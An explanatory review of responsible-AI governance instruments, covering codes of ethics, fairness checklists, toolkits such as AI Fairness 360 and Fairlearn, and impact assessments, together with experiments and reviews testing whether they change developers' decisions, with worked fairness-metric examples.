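# Ethics protocols and testing tools for responsible AI deployment: what has been proposed and what has been tested

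## What these instruments are and how to tell whether they work

Responsible AI is the usual name for efforts to build and use artificial intelligence so that it treats people fairly, works safely and leaves someone answerable when it goes wrong. Companies, governments and professional bodies at first published mostly statements of principle, but a commitment to justice gives an engineer little to act on. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 78% of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues. Codes of conduct, checklists, document templates, test software, assessments and audits followed. These instruments turn a principle into a task to carry out, a form to fill in or a test to pass. Some are the responsibility of the developer, the organisation that builds a system, and others of the deployer,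 the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, an employer or a government agency.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps a catalogue that listed 939 tools on 31 July 2025 but does not rate how well they work. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, found little evidence that any of the catalogued tools are widely used. It is harder to tell whether the instruments people do use change anything, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as change.

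### The kinds of instrument

A code of ethics sets out duties for the members of a profession or the staff of a company. A checklist turns such duties into questions or tasks that a team works through. A toolkit is software that measures a model, for example by comparing its error rates for men and women. Documentation means standard written records. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains, a model card gives a model's intended use, test results and limits, and a system card reports at greater length on safety tests and safeguards.

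An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about a planned system's likely effects. Reisman and colleagues proposed such assessments for algorithms in 2018, modeled on environmental assessments, according to the survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In an audit, someone independent of the builders examines the system. A bias audit measures how the system's results differ between groups, and New York City requires one for some hiring software. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require.

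These types of instrument overlap. Most impact assessments in AI ethics are checklists or questionnaires, according to a research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. In practice the instruments differ mainly in who does the work, when they do it, who sees the outcome and the consequences of ignoring it.

| Instrument | Who completes it | When | Who sees the result | Consequence of skipping or failing |
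|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Nobody; members or staff agree to follow it | On joining, then at all times | Usually nobody | Rarely any; a professional body can expel a member |
| Checklist | The product team | From design to launch | The team, sometimes its managers | None, unless the company adds one |
| Toolkit | Engineers, who run it on data and models | Mostly during testing | The team | None, unless the company sets a pass mark |
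| Documentation | The developer | At the release of a dataset, model or product | Deployers, researchers and the public, if the developer publishes it | Mostly criticism; legal penalties in some places |
| Impact assessment | The deployer, often a public agency | Before use, and again after major changes | The agency; the public where rules require it | Under a binding rule, the system may not start |
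| Audit | Someone independent of the builders | Usually on a finished system | The client; a regulator or the public where the law requires it | Fines under some laws; otherwise the client decides |
| Safety framework | The developer of a highly capable model | During development and before release | Company leadership; the public in part | Extra safeguards or delay, mostly on the company's own judgement |

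The last column probably matters most. An approval condition is a rule that work may not go ahead until someone has completed or passed the instrument. A checklist doesn't come with this rule, so the organisation has to add it. One company can require staff to complete a list of twenty questions before work proceeds, while another posts the same list on a web page and forgets about it.

Another weakness of documentation is that it doesn't update itself when a system's performance changes. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automated compliance checks, gives the example of a model card that reports a 3% hallucination rate (the share of answers in which a model makes things up). The card would still show 3% if the rate in live use rose to 9%.

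### Five levels of evidence

Imagine a company that makes software to spot skin cancer in photographs. It tells its staff to write a datasheet for every dataset they use to train a model. One of those datasets contains very few pictures of dark skin. Evidence that the datasheets work could come at any of five levels:

1. Uptake: most of the company's datasets have a datasheet.
2. Correct use: the datasheet for this dataset records the shortage of dark skin, and the team building the model reads it before choosing its data.
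3. Changed decision: the team, which would otherwise have trained on this dataset alone, collects more photographs.
4. Changed system: the finished model misses fewer cancers on dark skin than it would have done.
5. Less harm: fewer patients with dark skin get a late diagnosis.

Evidence gets scarcer and harder to collect further down the list. Counting files is enough to establish uptake, but showing that harm has fallen takes patient records and years of work. Success at one step doesn't establish success at the next, since an instrument can fail at any of them.

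An instrument can fail because people misuse it or because it is faulty. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) examined AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures of fairness or explainability that scholars had shown to be problematic. An official who followed such a tool exactly could still reach the wrong conclusion.

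Even if the datasheet is accurate and the team reads it, somebody still has to pay for the new photographs. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners met resistance from leadership when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. A changed decision can also leave the system much as it was. If the extra photographs all come from one clinic with one good camera, the model may still miss cancers in the blurry pictures patients take at home.

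The harm an AI system causes depends partly on how people use it. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline, where staff saw an algorithm's output for each call and decided whether to refer the case onward. Different workers made different decisions on the same output, and senior staff were more likely to refer. An algorithm that is fair in testing can therefore contribute to unfair decisions.

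Uptake can also understate an instrument's effect. If a company drops a dubious product to avoid assessing it, there is no completed form to count. Deng and colleagues found many reports of firms writing internal policies and hiring staff only because they expected regulation, before anyone enforced a rule.

### Compared with what?

In the list above, changed decisions, changed systems and reduced harm are all claims about what would have happened without the instrument, which nobody can observe directly. The change in the example could have had another cause, such as the company hiring a dermatologist in the same month as it introduced datasheets, or a newspaper embarrassing a competitor. Companies that volunteer to use an instrument are also likely to be more careful than others, so simply comparing adopters with everyone else makes the instrument look more effective than it is.

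The cleanest remedy is to assign the instrument at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. Researchers have done this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, by showing it to some programmers and withholding it from others. Where random assignment is impossible, a method known as difference-in-differences can help. Say that before the datasheet rule, 40 in every 100 of the company's projects used a dataset unsuited to the task, and a year later 20 did. Say that over the same year the figure at a similar company without the rule fell from 40 to 25. The estimated effect is then

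(40 − 20) − (40 − 25) = 5 projects in every 100,

a quarter of what the before-and-after figures alone suggest. The estimate holds only if the two companies would have followed parallel paths without the rule, which is an assumption and sometimes a heroic one.

Neither method transfers easily to AI development. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) use dataset documentation to illustrate the problem. A laboratory study can randomly assign some participants to use a documentation template, which supports a causal claim, but the task is artificial and the result may not hold in real work. A long study of daily work at several companies is closer to real use, but many other factors can affect the outcome. They add that the field has no agreed measures of success and no settled idea of what a control group would be.

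They suggest that evaluators at least write down a theory of change, the sequence of causal steps by which the tool should reach its goal. For dataset documentation, the theory is roughly that if the people who create the documentation record the relevant characteristics, and if practitioners review it before choosing a dataset, then practitioners will train models only on suitable data. Researchers can check each condition separately, and each draws attention to rival explanations. For instance, a practitioner may knowingly pick an unsuitable dataset because no other exists.

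### What reviewers have found

Three reviews indicate how much evidence of this sort exists. Kuehnert and colleagues asked the broadest question, whether makers check their tools at all. They searched two academic databases, added the tools from five earlier reviews, and kept 226 that offer concrete guidance, excluding pure statements of principle and very narrow techniques. They then looked in each tool's own documentation for any sign that its usability or effectiveness had been checked, and found one for 82 tools (36.3%).

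The 36.3% figure is low, given how little counted as a check. A hypothetical case study, which walks through an imagined use of the tool, was enough, and so were tests of the tool's code. Model cards, among the best-known instruments, qualified with two hypothetical case studies. The method also ignores tests that outsiders ran after publication. Kuehnert and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a busy organisation is unlikely to look for such tests. That seems right, but leaving them out makes the 36.3% a poor estimate of how many tools anyone has ever tested.

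Of the 82 checked tools, 78.0% address the tasks of the programmers and data scientists who build models, and 59.8% address model fitting. Only 23.2% cover deployment, 26.8% cover monitoring after deployment, and 9.8% are for the communities that a system affects. A hospital or council that buys a finished product therefore has far fewer of these tools to choose from than the firm that sold it.

Berman and colleagues looked more closely at what the checks consist of. From an initial list of 243 tools, they selected 27 and read 37 publications about them in depth. They chose the tools for variety, so the proportions in their sample do not describe the field as a whole. Their main contribution is to distinguish usability, which is how easily the intended people can apply a tool, from effectiveness, which is the extent to which using the tool causes its intended outcome in a given setting. Most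 of the evaluations they read dealt with usability, and only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Of those four, one studied a workshop guide in a classroom and another studied a guide across a series of pilot workshops. Both settings differ from that of a product team working to a deadline.

A typical evaluation gave one person a software toolkit and a public dataset, often an old one (the sample includes 1994 US census records), and recorded what the person did and said. This is a sensible way to test whether the interface is easy to understand, but it leaves out the manager, colleagues and launch date that the person would have at work. Several of the tools are also meant to interrupt people's habits and make them stop and think, so a smooth experience may be a bad sign. Berman and colleagues note that an easy tool can lead people to trust it too much.

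Two later studies had positive results about usability but did not show whether the instruments changed systems or decisions. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) found that short cards helped people identify and reflect on a system's risks better than full-length reports did. This comparison is relevant to correct use, but none of the participants had a system to change. In a project that RAi UK funded, delivery managers at Kainos, a software company, tried a set of cards with prompts about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They liked the cards and felt that the cards gave structure to their teams' decisions. According to RAi UK, the trial did not compare these teams with teams that went without the cards, so it cannot show which decisions the cards changed.

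Deng and colleagues provide the widest view of what happens inside companies, based on 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practice from 2019 to August 2025. They describe a partly encouraging trend. Before about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work, and few had heard of the toolkits. In later studies, practitioners describe these issues as part of their job, companies employ responsible AI engineers and ethics specialists, and teams adapt public toolkits and checklists to their own routines. In some firms, the quality of documentation now counts towards staff performance targets.

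More than 120 of the 161 studies report that even the people responsible for AI ethics work lack the expertise or training to do it well. More than 120 report that companies give it less priority than building and launching products. Over 100 find the available instruments too abstract for the task. Practitioners in several studies feared that their own procedures were turning into box-ticking.

Deng and colleagues connect this to what legal scholars call symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts the offices and paperwork that a law seems to require but carries on as before. Research on American anti-discrimination law documented this pattern decades ago. Firms built up personnel procedures, and courts took them as evidence of diligence even where practice had not changed. More ethics specialists and completed forms would therefore be expected whether responsible AI was succeeding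 or compliance was only symbolic.

It is rarely possible to distinguish these two from the studies behind the review, because most of them rely on what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants each. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Three studies observed people at their normal work, and two ran controlled experiments. This imbalance is partly due to the review's rules, which admitted only research with human participants from industry and so excluded, for example, any study that only tested a company's product before and after it adopted a checklist. Access is another reason, since companies seldom let outsiders observe a product team for months.

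An engineer can accurately report that her team runs a fairness toolkit without knowing whether it has changed the product. People who agree to be interviewed about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The apparent progress over time may also partly reflect whom researchers chose to interview. One of the studies that Deng and colleagues cite for the rise of dedicated testing procedures interviewed specialists in AI fairness, who would be the first to have them. Stronger evidence of progress comes from a 2023 follow-up with the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, who saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, although this is still a change in what people perceive. The complaints deserve some caution too, since specialists who say that their work needs more staff and money stand to benefit from saying so, but that is unlikely to be the only reason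 the complaints recur in three quarters of the studies.

Most of the 161 studies concern systems that predict or classify, such as credit scoring models. Few deal specifically with generative AI, which produces text or images. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies whose internal practice researchers have yet to study in this way.

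## Codes of ethics: two experiments with programmers

A code of ethics is the simplest of these instruments because nobody has to fill in a form or run a test. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018.

A code of ethics might change what programmers do in four ways. It can inform them of a duty they didn't know about. It can remind them, when it matters, of something they already believe. It can protect objectors, since refusing to build a feature is easier for someone who can cite the profession's rules. And it can give the profession grounds to discipline people. Researchers can test the first two effects with a questionnaire, because a person reading alone can learn from a code or be reminded by it. The other two are much harder to test because they depend on managers, colleagues and committees.

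### What the ACM code requires

The current code, which ACM (2018) published in a booklet with worked examples, has 25 principles, each with guidance. Many principles are general, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, but some of the guidance is specific. Computing professionals should collect only the minimum personal information that a system needs. They should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it. Anyone who sees signs of a dangerous risk has a duty to report it, and may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. ACM adds that misguided reports can also do harm.

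ACM describes its code of ethics as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and its worked examples support that description. In one, a fictional medical researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links anonymised genetic tests, diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn wants to publish the source code so that outsiders can check it for bugs, but strangers might use the tool to identify the people in the data. ACM's analysis cites the principles on harm and privacy. It suggests that Quinn first consult the ethics board that approved the study, and perhaps share the tool only on request and under restrictions. This advice is sensible, but most of it comes from the analyst's judgement. Someone else could cite the principle in favour of outside review and argue for publication.

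*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) takes this objection further and argues that codes fail, for conceptual reasons, at their main task of guiding engineers in uncertain situations. Even if that is right, a code could still be useful when the right answer is clear but the temptation to act otherwise is strong.

ACM enforces its code, but its penalties have limited reach. It accepts complaints about its members, and its ethics committee adjudicates them. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on human-computer interaction, lists the possible penalties, which include bans from events, leadership positions and awards, some for life. Such a ban would affect a researcher who depends on ACM conferences, but might not affect a programmer at a bank, since nobody needs ACM membership to write software. Penalties are also unlikely to deter people who never hear about them, and an article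 in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reports a complaint that ACM should disclose more about the violations it finds.

### Testing the ACM code on 168 people

ACM says that its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit. They also used a paid survey company to recruit professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience, 105 of whom completed the study.

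All participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers then split them at random into two groups. One group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and got a brief version of the code with a link to the full text. The other group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then worked through 11 short scenarios in random order. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

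Most of the scenarios came from a question-and-answer site for programmers, where the researchers had sorted 82 posts about ethics into themes such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. Others came from an earlier study of corporate codes. Two resembled recent scandals. In one, the developer can either download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. It was based on the case of an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, who took its software home and then left to work for a competitor. Waymo's lawsuit against Uber ended in a $245 million settlement.

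The ACM code includes a duty to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so this should be an easy case for anyone who has just read it. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code (84%) chose to stay at the office, as did 47 of the 56 who had not (84%).

The other scandal was Volkswagen's use of software that detected when inspectors were testing a diesel car and cut its emissions only then. One study estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. Volkswagen engineers raised objections with managers but did not go to the authorities. In the scenario, participants had to say whether they would write this kind of software.

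| Group | Would take the data home | Would write the test-evading software |
|---|---|---|
| Students shown the ACM code (29) | 0 | 5 |
| Students not shown it (34) | 1 | 7 |
| Professionals shown the ACM code (49) | 5 | 21 |
| Professionals not shown it (56) | 6 | 21 |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals.

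The researchers did find one difference between students who mentioned, after the questionnaire, that they recognised the Volkswagen story and those who did not. None of the 19 who mentioned it had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that stories of well-known disasters might influence developers where a code does not. But they did not randomly assign students to know the story, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result can't be checked against the older group.

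### How much the null result rules out

The experiment was small and could easily have missed a useful effect. In the Volkswagen scenario, 43% of the professionals who saw the code said they would write the software, compared with 38% of those who didn't, the opposite of the intended effect. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from a 13-point fall in willingness to cheat to a 24-point rise. A 13-point fall would mean that reading the code dissuades about a third of the people who would otherwise cheat, which most companies would welcome. The results do make a large effect, of 30 points or so, unlikely across most of the scenarios.

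Participants also had little time with the code. The researchers tracked the students' reading and repeated the analysis without those who had neither opened the full text nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. This excluded two people and did not change the results. Thirty seconds is not enough to absorb 25 principles, and a week of discussion might have had more effect. In some ways, though, the test favored the code, because participants saw it minutes before they made their choices, whereas only 39 of the 105 professionals had previously known that ACM had one.

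The comparison group matters more, in my view of most readers' first reaction to the result, than either of these points.

Its members had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compares the text of the code with a single sentence in favour of ethics. It suggests that the 25 principles add little to that sentence, but it cannot show whether the sentence itself had any effect.

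Participants were also describing what they would do, with no deadline, salary or manager involved. People tend to describe themselves as better than they are, although 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the cheating software. In the same questionnaire, 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Because the scenarios involved no real employer, the experiment did not test whether a code protects people who object or makes it possible to discipline people who break it.

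Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no effect. They cite one other study that found no effect and six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. Harrington's 1996 study of information systems staff found that codes had little effect on computer misuse, while a person's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the ACM experiment with programmers since 2018. Showing programmers the code most likely has a small effect or none, but even a small effect would be worthwhile because showing it takes so little effort.

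### Reminders against better data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment in which about 400 machine learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. The data came from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so the researchers knew the true scores. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total. Predictions from the same algorithm share its faults, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of engineers.

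Most of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a university machine learning bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions. According to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the trial, the skewed data had a realistic selection bias against women.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline |
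| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Skewed | A short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less scatter in the errors |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but worse algorithms overall than with the reminder alone |

The result for reminders depends on the difference between bias and variance. Bias is the average error, and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Leaving aside random noise in the scores themselves,

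mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Cowgill and colleagues found that reminders made the algorithms more accurate mainly by reducing variance. Suppose that a woman's true score is 260 and three engineers' algorithms predict 220, 240 and 260, which is 20 points too low on average. The squared bias is 400, the variance is about 267, and the mean squared error is about 667. After a reminder, the engineers work more carefully and their algorithms predict 235, 240 and 245. The variance falls to about 17 and the mean squared error to about 417, so the algorithms are much more accurate. The average prediction is still 20 points too low, but an employer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

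Better data did reduce it. About two thirds of the benefit came directly from the data. The rest came from the engineers, who worked longer hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to incentives when they had good data, because effort achieves more with better data. The researchers had varied these incentives at random; for students, they planned to vary the pass mark and the extra credit. The experiment's workshop summary reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much better the data would have to be to justify its cost.

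The technical guidance failed mostly because people didn't use it. One standard way to correct a sample is to give more weight to the people it underrepresents. If women are half of the population but a fifth of the sample, each woman counts 2.5 times and each man 0.625 times. This works only if the women in the sample resemble the women missing from it, and an engineer has to understand the method well enough to judge that. In their registered plan, the researchers had anticipated that programmers might misunderstand such advice, ignore it or apply it wrongly. Programmers who understood it did reduce bias, but they were probably better engineers to begin with, so their success doesn't show that the same guidance would have helped the others. Product-team checklists are partly an attempt to turn such advice into steps that people will follow.

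Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers. They found no evidence that engineers with low bias scores wrote less biased algorithms, or that women or members of minorities did. This raises doubts about codes of ethics, which work largely through the intentions of individuals, if they work at all.

The experiment covered only one prediction task, and its short reminder about bias was not a code of ethics. The researchers had planned to hire 200 developers but had only 60 freelancers, so most of the evidence comes from people with about a year of work experience. Still, this is stronger evidence than the ACM experiment because the researchers measured the systems that people built instead of asking what they would do. It also suggests that companies should spend money on representative data. The researchers gave that data to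 some of the engineers, but at work a manager usually decides whether to pay for it.

### Codes inside companies

Most programmers answer to an employer rather than a professional society, and many employers have their own codes. Research on these company codes provides weaker evidence than either experiment. The leading AI companies have also made public safety pledges, mainly about how they test and release their models.

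The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* (2025) compares large British companies' codes with their employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers. In 2023 the institute found public codes at 189 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms on the London stock market, and scored 108 of those codes above 7 out of 10. The 2025 study covered 105 companies that had a public code and at least 20 reviews. Companies with better codes had more satisfied employees, who also gave higher ratings for pay, culture, senior management and diversity. Better codes were not linked to higher ratings for career opportunities or work-life balance.

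The institute acknowledges that its methods cannot establish causes. For example, a well-written code is unlikely to raise anyone's salary, so the link with pay probably arises because well-run companies both write better codes and pay better. The institute also reports that merely having a code had no link with satisfaction, but it is hard to see how the study could test this, since the institute says every company in the sample had a code. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of ethical conduct, and the institute has a stake in the finding that a code's quality matters because it advises companies on their codes.

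In a newer project specifically on AI, the institute and Acteon, a workplace learning company, interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how staff use generative AI, as Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reported in June. Many said their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI outputs, according to Cambridge Network's *New research*. Some felt that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. Several tensions came up, such as between helping staff use AI and controlling how they use it.

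The most useful finding is that some leaders had no clear way to verify how their staff were using AI. This also limits the rest of the study, because those leaders can't tell whether a code has changed what staff do. Interviews with leaders can show where they think the problems are, but to find out whether its AI code works, a company would have to compare what staff do with and without it. For example, it could introduce the code in randomly chosen offices first and check how often staff in each office put confidential data into an unapproved chatbot.

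Engineers describe a different obstacle, in that they say they lack the authority or incentive to act on the risks they see. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could readily name risks, such as unfair automated decisions, and safeguards they wanted to add, but deadlines came first and raising concerns could damage a career. Employees have reasons to blame management for such failures, and interviews can't show how common the problem is. But if the engineers are right, they already know what a code would inform or remind them of.

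Programmers would get more from a code that protected them when they objected. Miklian and Hoelscher (2026), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley about their ethics and workplaces. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of the 421 respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The wording is vague, and some respondents may have had fairly harmless features in mind. Miklian and Hoelscher also warn that resisting such work could be "career-limiting". Rob Howard, a developer with twenty years' experience, told IT Brew that many organisations will move an objector to another project. A code might make it easier to ask for such a move, although the company could still give the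 work to someone else.

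## Fairness checklists and testing toolkits in product teams

Many product teams now use checklists to consider whom a system might treat unfairly, and toolkits to measure whether it does. A checklist can put an ethical objection on the agenda of a meeting the whole team already attends, whereas an engineer who cites a code of ethics usually objects alone, often after someone else has planned the work. Researchers have learned a good deal about how people use checklists and toolkits, but much less about whether they make products fairer.

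### A checklist designed with practitioners

Most early AI ethics checklists came from people who would not have to complete them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, cite aviation as a warning. Aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own routines, and pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the checklist was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that whether it worked depended on the airline's culture and procedures.

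The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, therefore recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists and designers. They interviewed 14 people about how their teams handled fairness while drafting a checklist from existing ones. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people put notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items they thought would be easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the list after each round.

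The finished list, published as Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, has six stages, each with suggestions for when to do it, mostly at meetings teams already hold.

| Stage | When | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Early planning; product approval | Consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose fairness criteria and decide how far the system may deviate from them |
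| Prototype | Code reviews; go/no-go discussions | Test the system with diverse users and break down the results by group |
| Build | Code reviews; reviews before shipping | Repeat the tests on the production version and update its documentation |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Agree on how to decide when to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Watch for unexpected groups of users and for deviation from the fairness criteria |

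Suppose a team is building software to select job applicants. At the envision stage, it lists everyone the software will affect and considers who would gain or lose power because of it. It also asks outsiders for their views, including whether any group would prefer that the software not exist. At the define stage, the team decides what fairness means for this product. If the prototype fails the team's criteria, the team revises it. If that is impossible, the team should document why, plan for the consequences and consider abandoning the project. The same instruction recurs throughout the first four stages.

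The checklist has no pass mark, and its preamble includes a warning that completing it will not guarantee fairness. Both choices reflect the practitioners' fears. One practitioner said that an item with a number to reach would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". The disadvantage is that a team with low standards can complete every item honestly and still launch its product as planned.

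### What could make the checklist fail

Fairness work in the participants' companies mostly depended on a few committed people, who often found problems by chance. They risked being known for slowing everyone down. One software engineer described being "paid to go fast" while competitors worked on a weekly schedule. Most participants liked the idea of a checklist because their companies completed official steps but dropped optional ones first.

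Participants also told Madaio and colleagues that teams would ignore a fairness checklist without visible support from senior leaders. They said product managers might complete the items superficially because they are rewarded for appearing to have done the right thing. One participant remembered software security checklists that had convinced people their products were secure when they were not. Others wanted companies to include fairness in their measures of team performance, although this would give teams another metric to game.

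Some checklist items were hard to carry out. Participants had little money and few methods for consulting the people a system would affect. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher working on predictive policing, who might interview the police but not the residents of the areas they patrol. Several participants also said their teams did not monitor fairness after launch, even when they had tested for it beforehand. People at startups had no formal development process into which a checklist could fit.

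In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. A health data team would add items on patient privacy law and go through the list in a half-day meeting at the start of a project. Another participant would group the items by theme instead of by the six stages. Someone in a policy role suggested adding fairness questions to the existing privacy review, because staff were tired of reviews. That would save time, but teams could easily end up considering only the fairness questions that fit on a privacy form.

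Turning the items into tasks took more effort than participants expected. The policy specialist loved the question about who gains and loses power, but predicted that colleagues would ask what to do about it. Most participants assumed that a product or project manager would adapt the list, with help from data scientists. Hardly anyone knew who would judge whether an item was complete. One participant called creating the template a "gray zone" with no clear owner.

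In their review, Deng and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the checklist, cite this follow-up as evidence of a notable shift towards teams customising checklists and building them into their work. The follow-up is too small and too hypothetical to show such a shift. Of its 13 participants, three had used this checklist and one had used another ethics checklist, while the others described what they would do. Neither study measured whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems.

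### What AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn compute

A team chooses its fairness criteria at the define stage and needs measurements to compare with them at the prototype stage. Two free software libraries can provide these measurements, AI Fairness 360 from IBM and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. For each person in a test set, the developer provides the model's decision, the correct decision and the person's group. The software calculates success and error rates for each group and reports the gap or ratio between them. AI Fairness 360 includes dozens of ready-made measures, and Fairlearn can also split almost any standard performance measure by group.

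With either library, a developer can narrow a gap by reweighting the training data, constraining the model during training, or applying a different cut-off score to each group after training. The last method is often the simplest, but United States law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

The hiring team from the earlier example might get these results:

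| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Selected applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 40 | 25 |
| Selected applicants who are unqualified | 0 | 15 |

The software selects 40 of the 100 applicants in each group, so both groups have a selection rate of 40%. The software is therefore perfectly fair under demographic parity, a criterion that requires equal selection rates. Its impact ratio, the measure used in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, is 40% ÷ 40% = 1, the best possible score.

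The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the software selects. It is 40 ÷ 50 = 80% in group A and 25 ÷ 50 = 50% in group B. The software therefore misses by 30 percentage points the fairness criterion known as equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection whatever their group. With only 50 qualified people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 48 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

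A third measure can hide the problem again. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software selects, which is 0 ÷ 50 = 0% in group A and 15 ÷ 50 = 30% in group B. AI Fairness 360 has a measure called average odds difference, the average of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. Here it is

½ × [(30% − 0%) + (50% − 80%)] = 0.

Zero is supposed to indicate equal treatment, but here the software rejects too many qualified people in group B and accepts too many unqualified ones, and the two errors cancel out. The library's other version, which ignores the minus signs, gives 30 points.

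Closing a gap doesn't necessarily help anyone. The team could equalise the true positive rates at 50% by rejecting 15 of the 40 qualified people it had selected from group A, but nobody in group B would be better off. The selection rate would also fall to 25% in group A while staying at 40% in group B, so the software would now fail the selection-rate test it had passed.

Even a flawless model can't always give two groups both equal selection rates and equal true positive rates. If 60 of 100 people in one group were qualified and 30 of 100 in the other, software that selected exactly those people would have a true positive rate of 100% in each group but selection rates of 60% and 30%.

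Teams cannot determine by calculation which measure to use. The true positive rate is closer to what most applicants would mean by fair treatment, but the hiring team needs to know who is qualified to compute it, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. If they rely on old ratings by managers who undervalued group B, the true positive rate will reflect the same error. The selection rate doesn't require judging who is qualified, so it is easier to compute and harder to dispute, but in this example it would not reveal any of the software's faults.

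### How developers use the toolkits

Many developers who want to use these toolkits do not understand such differences. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners could not distinguish measures based on selection rates from measures based on true positive rates. The toolkits seldom explained these measures well enough at the time. Practitioners have also misunderstood tools that explain a model's decisions. In one 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model.

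Participants in a 2022 study, also led by Deng, made the more basic mistake of trying to remove bias by deleting or ignoring sex, which they had identified as a sensitive attribute. A model can often infer sex from other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports team. If a product team also deletes sex from its test data, it can no longer compare the model's results for men and women.

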